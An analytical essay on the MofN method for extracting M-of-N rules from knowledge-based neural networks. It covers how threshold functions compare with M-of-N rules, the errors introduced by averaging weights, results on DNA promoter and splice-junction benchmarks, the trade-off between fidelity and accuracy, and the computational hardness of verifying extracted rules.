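Part of this variety comes from negating inputs, which M-of-N rules handle easily. OEIS's *N-equivalence classes of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* counts functions that differ only in which inputs are negated as one. Counted this way, there are 20 threshold functions for three inputs, 150 for four and 3,287 for five, compared with 14, 34 and 82 M-of-N rules. This comparison is fairer for a trained unit because the signs of its weights already show which antecedents to negate. For five inputs, the rules still cover only 2.5 percent of the functions.

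The gap keeps growing with the number of inputs, n. In *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, Xie (2026) proved that for large n, specifying one threshold function among all those on n inputs takes almost exactly n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits. For 100 inputs, that is about 9,476 bits, whereas a single M-of-N rule needs only about 165.

We can't infer from these shares how often MofN will fail on real units, because trained units aren't a random sample of threshold functions. A knowledge-based network starts with equal heavy weights, so apart from the effect of the tiny random changes, its units begin as M-of-N rules, and many may stay close to that form. A function that isn't an M-of-N rule may also differ from one on only a few inputs, and those inputs may be rare or impossible in practice.

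With more than one weight group, the method can recover many of the functions that a single M-of-N rule can't express. For three inputs, two sizes of weight are enough to produce all 104 threshold functions. The 48 that a single rule misses all have the form "A, or B and C" or the form "A, and B or C", where A can be any of the three inputs and any input can be negated. Giving A twice the weight of B and C produces either form, depending on the bias. If each link has its own group, the weighted rule can express every threshold function, but it is then just a copy of the unit.

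Extra groups make rules longer or less readable. Removing the weights from a rule with three groups of six antecedents can take up to 37 simpler rules. MofN's limit is five, so it would keep the weights. Baffes and Mooney object that such weighted rules are not strictly M-of-N rules, and argue that rules without weights are easier to understand.

### When grouping merges weights that matter

The number of groups depends on the distance at which the program stops joining them, so it can merge weights whose small difference affects the answer. Suppose a unit has a bias of 5.1 and weights of 5.2 from A, 5.0 from B and 5.0 from C. A alone is enough to activate the unit. Neither B nor C is enough alone, but together they give 10.0, so the unit computes "A, or both B and C".

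The weights are within 0.25 of each other, so the program puts all three in one group and gives each a weight of about 5.07. No single input now reaches the bias of 5.1, so the extracted rule is "at least 2 of {A, B, C}". This rule is wrong on one of the eight input combinations, when only A is true. If retraining lowers the bias to 5.0, the rule becomes "at least 1 of {A, B, C}", which is wrong on two combinations, when only B or only C is true. No bias can restore the original function, because the three inputs now have the same effect.

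When M is near half of N, many other threshold functions differ from the M-of-N rule on only one input. Anthony calls an input essential if changing a threshold function's answer on that input alone gives another threshold function. A 2-of-3 rule has six essential inputs out of eight, and changing its answer for the input where only A is true gives "A, or B and C". A 5-of-10 rule has 462 essential inputs, made up of the 210 with exactly four true antecedents and the 252 with exactly five. Anthony shows that threshold functions of ten variables have at most 20 essential inputs on average. Slightly unequal weights and a suitable bias can turn a 5-of-10 unit into any of the 462 threshold functions that differ from it on one input, but no single M-of-N rule expresses any of them exactly.

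But in the example with A, B and C, the loss is smaller than it looks from the rules. The sum is only 0.1 above the bias when A alone is on, and 0.1 below it when B alone is on. With the standard logistic curve, the unit's activation is 0.525 for A and 0.475 for B, so a link of weight 6 to the next unit would carry about 3.15 or 2.85. These outputs barely differ, and a curve five times as steep only moves the activations to 0.62 and 0.38. The assumption that units are either on or off fails here, so even the rule "A, or B and C" would misdescribe what the unit passes on.

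Output units are an exception. Towell and Shavlik count an example as correctly classified when every output is within 0.5 of the right value, so activations of 0.525 and 0.475 give different answers. In an output unit, a margin of 0.1 can decide the classification, and merging the three weights would change the result.

### How far averaging can move a sum

We can calculate from the weights alone which inputs are at risk. Averaging replaces each weight in a group with the group's mean. For each link that is on, this changes the unit's sum by the mean minus the original weight. These differences add up to zero over the whole group, so the total increase equals the total decrease. Each total is half of the total absolute deviation, the sum of the weights' distances from their mean.

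The largest change therefore occurs when only the links above the mean are on, or only those below it. Since this can happen in every group at once, the limit for the whole unit is

largest shift = ½ × (sum over all links of |weight − mean of its group|)

If an input's margin is greater than this, averaging can't change the unit's answer. The limit on the shift also holds when the inputs are partly on, because intermediate activations only produce shifts between the two extremes.

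In the unit with weights of 5.2, 5.0 and 5.0, the weights deviate from their mean by about 0.133, 0.067 and 0.067, so the largest shift is 0.133. Only three of the eight inputs (A alone, B alone and C alone) have margins smaller than that, and of these only A alone crosses the threshold. The other five have margins of at least 4.9.

The bound can flag an input even when averaging the weights doesn't change the unit's output. Z has weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0 in one group and 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0 in the other, so averaging shifts its sum by at most 0.33. One of the 128 inputs has a smaller margin than that. It turns on the 6.2 link and all four small links, which gives a sum of 10.6, or 0.3 below the bias. Averaging the small weights doesn't change this sum because all four links are on, and averaging the large weights lowers it further below the bias, so Z's output stays the same.

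Averaging weights is riskier in large groups than in small ones. If the weights in a group of n links lie within 0.25 of each other, averaging can shift the sum by at most n/16. A unit that KBANN builds from a conjunction starts with margins of at least 2, so a shift that large would take at least 32 links. With 32 links, it would happen only if half of the weights were at each end of the range and the input switched on exactly one of those halves. Most inputs would cause much smaller shifts, typically about 0.35 if each of the 32 links were on independently half the time. A group formed by joining nearest neighbours could cover a wider range than 0.25, which would raise the limit in proportion.

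Dropping a group can move the sum much further, because it removes the group's whole contribution. The total shift is therefore at most half the absolute deviation in the remaining groups, plus the largest possible contribution of each dropped group. For Z, this limit is 0.13 + 4.4 = 4.53. Two large links alone have a margin of only 1.1 or 1.3, so the limit can't show that dropping the small group is safe. The exact test can, because it doesn't assume that a narrow margin and a large loss occur together.

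The heuristic test gives no such guarantee for inputs outside the training set, but retraining the bias can reduce the damage. Suppose the program drops 40 links of weight 0.1, which together contribute between 0 and 4. Lowering the bias by 2 reduces the largest possible error from 4 to 2. If between 15 and 25 of the links are on in every realistic input, the error is at most 0.5. Since the bias is the same for every input, retraining it can replace the typical contribution of a dropped group, but not the variation around it.

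## Benchmark tests on DNA sequences: accuracy and size of the rules

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology, because we can't determine by mathematics alone how closely the units of a real trained network resemble M-of-N rules. These were among the few real problems at the time that had both an approximately correct set of rules and a collection of classified examples, and other researchers had already used them to test programs that revise rules.

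In both problems, each example is a short stretch of DNA, written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, one for each kind of nucleotide. In the rules, positions in the string are numbered from a fixed reference point. Position −1 is just before this point and position 1 is just after it, so there is no position 0.

### The promoter problem

The first task is to tell promoters from other DNA. A promoter is a site where the protein RNA polymerase binds to DNA to start copying a gene. Each example has 57 nucleotides, 50 before the point where copying starts and seven after it. The network has four input units for each position, or 228 in total.

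Half of the 106 examples are promoters from the bacterium *E. coli* that Hawley and McClure compiled in 1983. The other 53 are random extracts from a single fragment of viral DNA about 1,500 nucleotides long. RNA polymerase doesn't bind to this fragment, so it probably contains no promoters. The extracts add up to 3,021 nucleotides, so some must overlap, and they are less varied than 53 sequences from different places would be.

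Under the 14 starting rules, a promoter needs both contact and conformation. Contact requires both the minus-35 and minus-10 regions, which lie about 35 and 10 nucleotides before the start of the gene. Conformation is a twist in the DNA that lines up these two binding sites. Minus-35, minus-10 and conformation each have four alternative definitions. For example, one minus-35 rule requires TTGAC at positions −36 to −32, and one conformation rule requires 17 particular nucleotides between positions −47 and −1.

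These rules are far too strict. They come from consensus sequences, which list the most common nucleotide at each position, but few real promoters match a consensus sequence at every position. The rules reject all 106 examples, half of which are promoters, so their accuracy is 50 percent. Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, removed the conformation rules and found that the remaining rules still accepted only 4 of the 53 promoters.

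### The splice-junction problem

In higher organisms, cells cut stretches called introns out of the RNA copy of a gene before using it to make a protein. The stretches they keep are called exons, and the boundaries between introns and exons are splice junctions. In the splice-junction benchmark, a program must classify the centre of a 60-nucleotide sequence as an exon-to-intron boundary (a donor), an intron-to-exon boundary (an acceptor), or neither.

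The data come from *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, by Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik. They collected 745 donors and 751 acceptors from primate genes in the GenBank database. The other 1,694 examples are stretches of the same genes that don't cross a boundary. They preferred these to randomly generated strings because real DNA is far from random. Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on a random selection of 1,000 of the 3,190 examples to save computing time.

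This problem has 21 starting rules, and 18 of them only define stop codons, the three-letter signals that end a protein. The donor rule requires nine nucleotides in a row to fit a pattern, with no stop codon nearby. The acceptor rule is similar but has a shorter pattern and also requires a region rich in C and T. The rule defining this region, which came from biology textbooks, is already an M-of-N rule. It requires at least 6 of the ten positions from −15 to −6 to be C or T.

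The starting rules classify 61 percent of the examples correctly, but Towell and Shavlik point out that this is mostly because they so often classify examples as "neither". About half the examples belong to that class. The rules correctly classify 40 percent of the acceptors and only 3 percent of the donors.

### How the tests worked

Towell and Shavlik used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the examples into ten equal parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They repeated this procedure ten times with different divisions and averaged the results.

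They compared MofN with four other ways of producing rules:

| Method | Uses the starting rules | Trains a network | Form of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MofN | Yes | Yes | M-of-N, some with weights |
| Subset search | Yes | Yes | Conjunctions |
| EITHER | Yes | No | Conjunctions |
| LINUS | As extra input features | No | Conjunctions |
| C4.5 | No | No | Conjunctions |

C4.5, by Ross Quinlan, learns decision trees from the examples alone and then converts them into rules. Towell and Shavlik had it build ten trees from each training set and combine the resulting rules into one final set. LINUS, by Džeroski and Lavrač, determines which conclusions of the starting rules are true for each example. It then adds these conclusions to the features and passes everything to a learning program, here C4.5.

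Towell and Shavlik took EITHER's promoter results from the 1991 thesis of Dirk Ourston, who developed EITHER with Mooney. EITHER can't work with starting rules that contain negation, such as "no stop codon", so it has no results on splice junctions.

The comparison between MofN and subset search is the easiest to interpret, because both start from the same trained networks and differ only in how they extract rules. EITHER differs from MofN in two ways, since it has no network and no M-of-N rules. If MofN does better than EITHER, we can't tell which difference is responsible.

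### Accuracy on new sequences

On promoters, MofN's rules were more accurate than those of all four other methods, with at least 99 percent confidence. The other four were about equally accurate. C4.5 did slightly better than LINUS even without access to the starting rules, but not significantly. MofN's rules didn't differ significantly in accuracy from the networks they came from.

The rules from subset search and EITHER were about equally accurate on the test examples. EITHER overfitted the training set, so its rules were perfect on the training examples but much worse on new ones. The rules from subset search were nearly as inaccurate on the training examples as on the test examples, because subset search had failed to capture much of what the network had learned.

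On splice junctions, by contrast, MofN, C4.5, LINUS and the networks were statistically indistinguishable, and only subset search was much worse. Towell and Shavlik had already found MofN more accurate than subset search on both problems, with 99.5 percent confidence, in their 1991 conference paper, which used eleven repetitions instead of ten.

MofN outperforms subset search on both tasks, at least the version that extracts about 300 rules. It outperforms methods without a network only on promoters. On splice junctions, C4.5 produced equally accurate rules and needed no starting rules.

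The number of training examples probably explains part of the difference. Cross-validation leaves about 95 training sequences for promoters and 900 for splice junctions, and starting rules help most when examples are scarce. On the splice-junction data, Noordewier and colleagues found that with 100 training examples or fewer, networks built from the rules made less than half as many errors as networks with random starting weights. With large training sets, the randomly initialized networks were slightly better, with an error rate of 5.5 percent against 6.4 percent.

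The small number of promoters also limits how much we can conclude from the first test. One misclassified sequence changes the accuracy by almost a percentage point. Repeating the cross-validation averages out luck in how the data are split and in the starting weights, but every repetition uses the same 106 sequences. We can therefore infer little from the confidence level about how the methods would compare on a new set of promoters.

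Shavlik reported a separate test in which each of the 106 promoter sequences was classified after training on the other 105. The knowledge-based network made 4 errors, an ordinary backpropagation network made 8, and the decision-tree program ID3 made 19. A method that O'Neill had designed specifically for promoters made 12. The test didn't include extracted rules, but it shows that the networks MofN had to match were very accurate.

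Ortega's analysis suggests that the promoter problem is unusually favourable to M-of-N rules. After removing the conformation rules, Ortega allowed each minus-35 and minus-10 rule to be true with up to two of its antecedents unmet. This change involved no learning, yet it raised accuracy to 93.4 percent (99 of 106 sequences). A method that tolerates a couple of mismatches therefore has a large advantage on this dataset, whether or not it uses a network. Baffes and Mooney had already tested this in 1993 by adding M-of-N rules to a program that edits rules directly.

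Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that their two problems might be ideally suited to the method, because sequence analysis often involves M-of-N-like concepts. They noted that both sets of starting rules are too strict, and that knowledge-based networks work slightly better with rules that are too strict than with rules that are too loose. They called for tests on a broader range of problems.

### How many rules, and how long

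Subset search extracted an average of 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents on promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents on splice junctions. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the starting sets and about the same number of antecedents. EITHER, LINUS and C4.5 also produced small sets.

Shortening the output of subset search makes it much less accurate. To have an example they could print, Towell and Shavlik limited the search to 36 rules for promoters, which classified only 75 percent of test sequences correctly.

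Individual rules from subset search, however, are slightly shorter on average than MofN's and contain fewer negative antecedents. They have about five antecedents each on promoters and three on splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik concluded that a single rule from subset search is often easier to understand than one of MofN's, but that MofN's set as a whole is usually easier because it is much smaller and less repetitive.

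Towell and Shavlik's way of counting favours MofN. They counted its rules before the last step of the method, when each unit still has exactly one rule. That step removes the weights and can increase the number of both rules and antecedents, as in the earlier example where one weighted rule with seven antecedents became three rules with 14. They also left the weights out of the count. They acknowledged that the figures "blithely ignore these complications".

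The method of counting antecedents also made LINUS's rule sets look larger. When a LINUS rule used a conclusion from the starting rules, the count included all the antecedents behind that conclusion. If each conclusion had counted as one antecedent, LINUS's rule sets would have been about as small as C4.5's. By contrast, MofN's promoter rule refers to minus-35 and minus-10, and each counts as one antecedent because MofN's rule set defines it separately.

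Towell and Shavlik printed a set of rules that MofN extracted from a network trained on all 106 promoter examples. It has nine rules with about 70 antecedents, while the starting set has 14 rules with 81. But 36 of those 81 antecedents belong to the four conformation rules, which the extracted set doesn't contain. Without them, the theory grew from 45 antecedents to about 70.

### What the promoter rules say

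The first extracted rule classifies a sequence as a promoter if it has both the minus-10 and minus-35 regions. Four rules define each region, which is present if any of them is true.

One of the minus-35 rules came through training unchanged. It still requires T, T, G, C and A at positions −36, −35, −34, −32 and −31. Another is a looser version of a starting rule that required the six nucleotides CTTGAC from position −37. The new version drops the T at −36 and requires at least 3 of the remaining five:

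- position −37 is C
- position −35 is T
- position −34 is G
- position −33 is A
- position −32 is C

Towell and Shavlik describe this kind of change as the general pattern. The extracted rules mostly use the same nucleotides as the starting rules but no longer require all of them.

Some rules also contain nucleotides that count against a promoter. One minus-10 rule requires at least 2 of three antecedents, C at −12, A at −11 and T at −7. It also requires that none of the following is true:

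- position −12 is A or G
- position −11 is C, G or T
- position −7 is C or G

The second list excludes every nucleotide but A at position −11, so the first list's antecedent for that position is true whenever the rule is satisfied. Only one more antecedent from the first list is needed, and the second list's other exclusions leave three possibilities for positions −12, −11 and −7: C, A and A; C, A and T; or T, A and T. The last is one of the original minus-10 rules, so training has added two alternatives to it, but this is hard to see from the extracted rule.

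A third example keeps its weights. One starting rule for minus-10 required T at −13, A at −12, A at −10 and T at −8. The extracted version gives each of these nucleotides a weight of 3.8, gives two others a weight of 3.0, and gives two more a weight of −3.0. The rule is true if the total exceeds 10. We can write it as a table of scores:

| Position | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −13 | −3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
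| −12 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

A sequence with the original nucleotides at −13, −12 and −10 scores 11.4, so the rule is true whatever is at −8. If only the nucleotide at −10 differs from the original, the rule is still true with C (a total of 14.4) or G (11.4), but false with T (8.4). The starting rule accepted one of the 256 possible combinations of nucleotides at these four positions, and the new rule accepts 26.

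The most striking change is that the conformation rules have disappeared. EITHER also dropped them, and LINUS rarely used them. Towell and Shavlik took this to suggest that nucleotides outside the two binding regions matter less than the conformation hypothesis implies. Ortega adds that the hypothesis had weak biological support and that an expert Ourston consulted agreed with removing it.

The programs all learned from the same promoter data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The conformation rules also required exact matches at up to 17 positions. Their disappearance shows that these rules didn't help separate the 53 promoters from the other sequences, but a looser description of the same conformation might have.

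### The weights that remain

Five of the eight rules for minus-10 and minus-35 still have weights on their antecedents. Only three have the M-of-N form, counting the conjunction that training left unchanged. A very similar rule set published earlier, in the 1991 conference paper, has even more weighted terms, some with weights as small as 0.5.

Baffes and Mooney's objection that weighted rules are not strictly M-of-N applies to all five. Their own program, NEITHER, can change only a rule's antecedents and how many of them must be true. They argued that this restriction also guides learning more strongly, because it leaves fewer rules to choose from. They added that, for promoters, the rules from the network had more antecedents than the starting rules, while NEITHER's had slightly fewer.

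In 1991, before this objection appeared, Towell and Shavlik defended the extracted rules on the grounds that biologists could rewrite them in a form very similar to the weight matrices they already used. A weight matrix gives a score to each nucleotide at each position of a site, and a sequence qualifies if its total score is high enough. The table above is a small weight matrix. Biologists had also used such matrices for splice junctions. Noordewier and colleagues mention a 1984 method by Rodger Staden that learns the scores from true and false examples of a site, much as a simple neural network would.

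This is a good answer for molecular biologists, but it doesn't help readers in fields where nobody uses weight matrices. It also gives up part of the original aim, because readers can apply a true M-of-N rule just by counting, and five of the eight rules are weighted. A weighted rule is a smaller and tidier version of the trained unit, which is still a large improvement on a network with 3,000 links.

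Some of these weights could have gone. One of the five rules is:

minus-10 is true if 10 < 3.0 × (number true among T at −13, A at −12, T at −11, T at −8) + 1.8 × (number true among G at −10, A at −9)

All four of the first group give 12.0, which is enough. Three give 9.0, and one antecedent from the second group raises this to 10.8. Two from each group give only 9.6. If we take the printed numbers as exact, two rules can replace this one:

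- All four of the first group are true.
- At least 3 of the first group and at least 1 of the second are true.

Two is well under the article's limit of five, so the weights should have been removed from this rule. The printed rules may follow the stricter limit of the conference version.

The rule in the table of scores can be replaced by two rules without weights, because each position holds only one nucleotide. Both require that position −13 is not A and position −10 is not T. The first also needs at least three of the four original nucleotides, and the second needs at least two of them and at least one of G at −13 and C at −10. If we treated the rule's eight antecedents as independent, we would need seven rules, which is over the limit, but most of the seven cover impossible cases, such as a sequence with both T and A at position −13. So part of Baffes and Mooney's objection concerns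 how MofN simplifies its rules, and a better last step could have addressed that part without changing the network.

### Are the rules easy to understand?

Towell and Shavlik judged how understandable the rules were by counting and reading them. Their article reports no test in which biologists or anyone else had to apply the rules, explain a decision with them or choose between two sets. Baffes and Mooney didn't test readers either, and wrote only that NEITHER's smaller rule sets were "presumably easier to understand".

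Towell and Shavlik draw on psychology to interpret the counts. They cite a 1956 book by Bruner, Goodnow and Austin for the claim that people are unlikely to understand rules with many antecedents, and a 1962 study by Neisser and Weene for the claim that negated antecedents are harder to evaluate. They also cite George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven", which concerns how much information people can handle at once, to argue that the average rule from either extraction method is well within human limits. But individual rules vary a lot, and the longest in the printed promoter set have more than a dozen antecedents in three weight groups, some of them negative. Towell and Shavlik left weights and negation out of their measure of difficulty because they had no principled way to score them.

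In 1992, Shavlik called measuring comprehensibility a major open question, because extraction methods are hard to compare without a good measure. The minus-10 rule that allows only three combinations shows why counting antecedents isn't enough. The rule has six antecedents as an M-of-N rule with exceptions and nine when written out as three conjunctions, so the M-of-N version is shorter. But a biologist could check a sequence against the three conjunctions at a glance, and would need several steps of reasoning to work out from the M-of-N version that only three combinations are allowed.

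## Agreement with the network, and where it is lost

Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity in the same cross-validation runs that gave their accuracy results. For each trained network, they counted how often the extracted rules gave the network's answer on the training examples. They also worked out the rate separately for examples that the network got right and wrong:

| Task and method | All training examples | Network right | Network wrong |
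|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions, subset search | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters, subset search | 87% | 90% | 24% |

MofN's rules match the network more often than subset search's rules do on both tasks. On splice junctions, MofN's rules disagree with the network on 7 percent of examples, compared with 14 percent for subset search. With either method, the rules are much less likely to match the network on examples it gets wrong.

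### What the figures mean for the network's mistakes

The promoter problem has only two possible answers, so when the network is wrong and the rules give a different answer, the rules are right. The 10 percent in the table therefore means that MofN's rules correctly classified 90 percent of the training sequences that the network got wrong.

Correcting the network's mistakes makes the rules a better classifier but a worse explanation of the network. If the network rejects a known promoter, the rules usually accept it, so they can't explain the rejection. A biologist can discover this by applying the rules to the sequence, but not by reading the rules alone. The splice-junction problem has three possible answers, so the rules and the network can both be wrong in different ways. On that problem, the rules corrected at most 69 percent of the network's mistakes.

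Accurate rules would produce this pattern even if they had no connection with the network. Perfect rules written by an expert who had never seen the network would agree with it on every example the network got right and on none it got wrong. The rules also fail more often where the network fails, which is better evidence of a connection. On promoters, MofN's rules are wrong on 2 percent of the examples the network gets right and on 10 percent of those it gets wrong. For subset search, the figures are 10 and 24 percent. This evidence is still weak, because some sequences may be hard for any classifier.

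Subset search produces rules that are wrong more often in general, so they also agree with more of the network's errors. This higher agreement doesn't show that subset search explains those errors better.

All the figures for agreement on the networks' mistakes rest on few cases. Overall agreement should be an average of the rates for examples the network gets right and examples it gets wrong, weighted by how often each occurs, so we can estimate the networks' error rates from the three figures. On splice junctions, the table implies that the networks misclassified about 2 or 3 percent of their training examples, or 20 to 30 out of 900. On promoters, the figures for subset search imply 4 or 5 percent, or about four sequences out of 95. Repeating the runs adds less information than it seems, because each promoter sequence is in the training set in nine runs out of ten. A handful of difficult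 sequences may account for most of the mistakes.

### An average that is too high

The same calculation fails for MofN on promoters. No weighted average of 98 percent and 10 percent can equal 99 percent. Rounding doesn't explain this, because the overall figure must be at least 98.5 percent and the figure for correct answers must be below that. If the networks misclassified 4.5 percent of the training promoters, as the row for subset search implies, overall agreement should be about 94 percent.

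The way the rates were averaged over runs might explain the discrepancy. A network that makes no mistakes on its training set has no rate of agreement on mistakes. If Towell and Shavlik left such networks out of the averages for the two separate rates but included them in the overall figure, that figure need not be a weighted average of the two rates. Suppose half of the networks made no mistakes and their rules matched them perfectly. Suppose the others each made one mistake in 95 examples, and their rules agreed with 98 percent of the correct answers and 10 percent of the mistakes. Overall agreement would then be 98.5 percent, which rounds up to 99.

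The article doesn't describe the averaging, so this is only a possibility. A misprint is another, as the article's text gives 87 percent for subset search on splice junctions, where the table has 86. The 99 percent figure is therefore uncertain, but MofN leads on promoters either way, since even 94 percent is well above 87.

A more serious limitation is that the table covers only training examples. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) gives the usual definition of fidelity as agreement on test examples. Towell and Shavlik didn't report this agreement, and their accuracy results only set limits on what it could be. It is probably lower than agreement on training examples, because the method uses those examples to decide which groups of links to drop and how to reset the biases.

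The table also covers only final answers. A promoter needs both the minus-35 and minus-10 regions, so if minus-10 is absent, an error in the extracted definition of minus-35 has no effect on the answer. Such errors could go unnoticed in most sequences that aren't promoters. The extracted rules can therefore have high fidelity at the output and still misdescribe what a hidden unit detects, which is a problem for a biologist who wants to compare that unit's definition with the starting rule.

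### Which steps change the answers

The last two steps of the method only restate the altered network, so any disagreement with the original network must come from treating units as on or off, averaging the weights, eliminating groups or retraining the biases. Towell and Shavlik measured only the combined effect. To measure how much each cause contributed, they would have had to compare the altered network's answers with the original's after each step.

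The agreement lost by treating units as on or off depends on when the program forces them to behave that way. Shavlik describes steepening the units' activation curve during the final stages of training, so the finished network's units are already nearly on or off, and extraction loses little by treating them that way. In the 1993 article, the steepening happens in the retraining step, after training has finished, so any answers it changes count as disagreements between the network and the rules.

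Averaging probably loses less agreement than elimination, since it can change a unit's answer only for inputs whose margin is below the limit calculated earlier from the weights. The heuristic test used in elimination can remove groups of low-weight links that matter for inputs outside the training set.

The heuristic test may also favour correct answers over the network's own answers. Towell and Shavlik don't discuss this effect, which is inferred from the conference paper's version of the test. That version keeps a group only if some example would no longer be classified correctly without it. An example that the network already gets wrong can't meet this condition, so it never causes the program to keep a group.

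Suppose the minus-35 unit has a bias of 10, and a sequence that isn't a promoter gives it a sum of 10.6, of which 1.2 comes from a group of light links. The unit switches on, and the network wrongly accepts the sequence. Without the group, the sum would be 9.4, the unit would stay off, and the network would reject the sequence. If no correctly classified example depends on the group, the program drops it, and the rules reject the sequence that the network wrongly accepts.

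The procedure in the 1993 article would keep this group, because removing it switches the unit off. If the program followed that procedure, elimination doesn't favour correct answers in this way, and we need another explanation for the low agreement on mistakes.

Bias retraining is probably one step where agreement is lost. Backpropagation needs a target for each example, which could be either the correct answer or the original network's answer. Neither paper states outright which one the program used. In the conference paper, Towell and Shavlik write only that the step adjusts the network to fit the assumption that units are on or off. But the article's stated reason for retraining is to repair the altered network's errors, which suggests that the targets were the correct answers. If so, retraining pushed the rules away from the original network's answer on every example that network got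 wrong.

Using the network's outputs as targets would have removed this pressure. It would also have let the program retrain on sequences whose correct classification was unknown, since the network can classify any sequence.

Narrow margins, rather than a preference for correct answers, might explain part of the pattern. A training example that the network still misclassifies when training stops may lie close to the threshold, where a slight change in the weights can reverse the answer. The same change would also reverse some correct answers with narrow margins. Comparing right and wrong answers with equal margins could separate the two explanations, but the article doesn't report margins.

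### Why rules can beat their network

Some extracted rule sets classified unseen examples better than the networks they came from, which Towell called surprising in his thesis. In early tests, the rules were significantly more accurate than the networks on both DNA tasks, with 99 percent confidence. In the 1993 article, they were still slightly more accurate on splice junctions, but the difference was no longer significant.

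Towell and Shavlik argued that the form of the rules couldn't be responsible, because a network can express everything that M-of-N rules can and more. This rules out greater expressive power as the cause, but the rules could still benefit from being less expressive. Towell and Shavlik's own explanation is consistent with this. They proposed that extraction reduces overfitting, which happens when a network learns accidental features of its training examples. The promoter network could easily overfit, since it has about 3,000 links and only about 95 training sequences. If the accidental features depend mainly on light links, elimination removes them.

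The best evidence for this explanation is that the rules lost their significant advantage when Towell and Shavlik modified training to reduce overfitting. In the conference experiments, for example, they trained on eight tenths of the data, tested on one tenth and used the remaining tenth to decide when to stop training. The networks became more accurate on unseen examples, while the rules' accuracy stayed about the same. The rules would gain little if extraction had already discarded most of the overfitting that the new training prevented.

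Towell and colleagues also compared performance on training and test examples, and found a smaller difference for MofN's rules than for the networks. On splice junctions, the rules did worse than the networks on the training examples but slightly better on the test examples, as the overfitting explanation predicts. A small difference doesn't by itself mean that the rules are accurate, since the rules from subset search also perform about equally on both sets but are inaccurate on both.

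Towell and Shavlik's remaining argument is an analogy with pruning, which removes unnecessary parts of a network. They regarded rule extraction as an extreme form of pruning. Mozer and Smolensky had published a pruning method in 1988, and Le Cun and colleagues another in 1989. Such methods had improved accuracy on test examples, which the researchers generally attributed to reduced overfitting. The comparison is reasonable, but MofN also averages weights and retrains biases, so elimination may not account for all of its improvement in accuracy.

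If the rules are more accurate than the network because they omit part of what it learned, then they gain accuracy by disagreeing with it, which lowers their fidelity. Suppose the rules correct the network on 4 percent of examples and get wrong another 3 percent that the network got right. Their accuracy is only 1 percentage point higher, but they disagree with the network on at least 7 percent of examples. In general, the disagreement is at least as large as the gain in accuracy and can be much larger.

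When a network gets an example wrong, the rules can match either the network or the correct answer. Zhou calls this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, and cites the 1993 article among several studies in which rules outperformed their networks. Perfect fidelity would have brought those rules' accuracy down to the networks'. Zhou concludes that researchers should choose one goal, ignoring fidelity if they want an accurate and readable classifier and ignoring accuracy if they want to understand the network. For the second goal, Zhou considers rules that outperform the network undesirable because they don't show how it works.

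The rules MofN extracts classify accurately, but they reproduce the network's correct answers much better than its mistakes. The dilemma explains only part of the disagreement in the table. On splice junctions, the rules differ from the network on 7 percent of training examples. About 5 of those 7 percentage points come from examples that the network got right, where the rules lost both fidelity and accuracy.

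### Agreement on a sample and proof for every input

There are about 2 × 10³⁴ possible promoter sequences of 57 nucleotides, and the experiments used 106. If the rules and the network agreed on all of 300 new sequences chosen at random, we could be 95 percent confident that they disagree on less than 1 percent of sequences from the same source. We still couldn't be sure that they agree on any particular untested sequence, or on sequences from other sources.

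Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, described one way to prove that a rule agrees with the network on every input. The method gives each unit a range of possible activations and repeatedly narrows the ranges, using the weights that connect the units. To test a rule, we assume that its conditions are true and its conclusion is false. If the ranges become contradictory, no input can violate the rule. If they don't, the test is inconclusive, because the ranges may be too loose to reveal a contradiction.

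Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, analysed how hard it is to settle such questions in every case. The analysis covers two classes of network. In ReLU networks, each unit outputs its sum when that is positive and 0 otherwise. In Boolean networks, the units are fully on or off and every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1. The rules can set ranges for individual inputs, set limits on weighted sums of inputs, or require at least, at most or exactly M of N conditions. (For Boolean inputs, the first two kinds amount to the same thing.)

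For all these combinations, Wurm proved that deciding whether a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that we can check quickly, which here is essentially an input that breaks the rule. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can check every rule against every network in time polynomial in their size.

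The proof for ReLU networks uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives and at least one must hold. Wurm builds a network whose output reaches 1 only if its input satisfies the formula. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast way to check rules would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

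For Boolean networks, the difficulty in Wurm's proof comes from the rule, not the network. Each condition in the rule can be a complicated logical formula, whereas MofN's conditions are simple facts or named intermediate conclusions. But simple conditions don't make the general problem easy. A 3-SAT clause is a 1-of-3 rule, and a 3-SAT formula is a conjunction of such rules. Two levels of M-of-N rules can therefore express any 3-SAT formula, and so can a network of on-or-off units with suitable weights. Deciding whether that network's output ever differs from the rule "always false" is as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

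Wurm also considered whether a set of rules contradicts itself and whether it determines the output for every input. Both questions are co-NP-hard for the same kinds of rule. MofN avoids them by giving each unit one definition and treating the unit as off whenever that definition is not met, so every unit gets exactly one truth value for each input.

Wurm also shows that a finite set of such rules can't fully determine what a ReLU network computes unless its output is constant. Otherwise, the output can always change slightly in some small region without breaking a rule. This limit applies to numerical inputs and outputs. There are finitely many DNA sequences of a fixed length, and the answers are yes or no, so M-of-N rules could in principle match a network on all of them.

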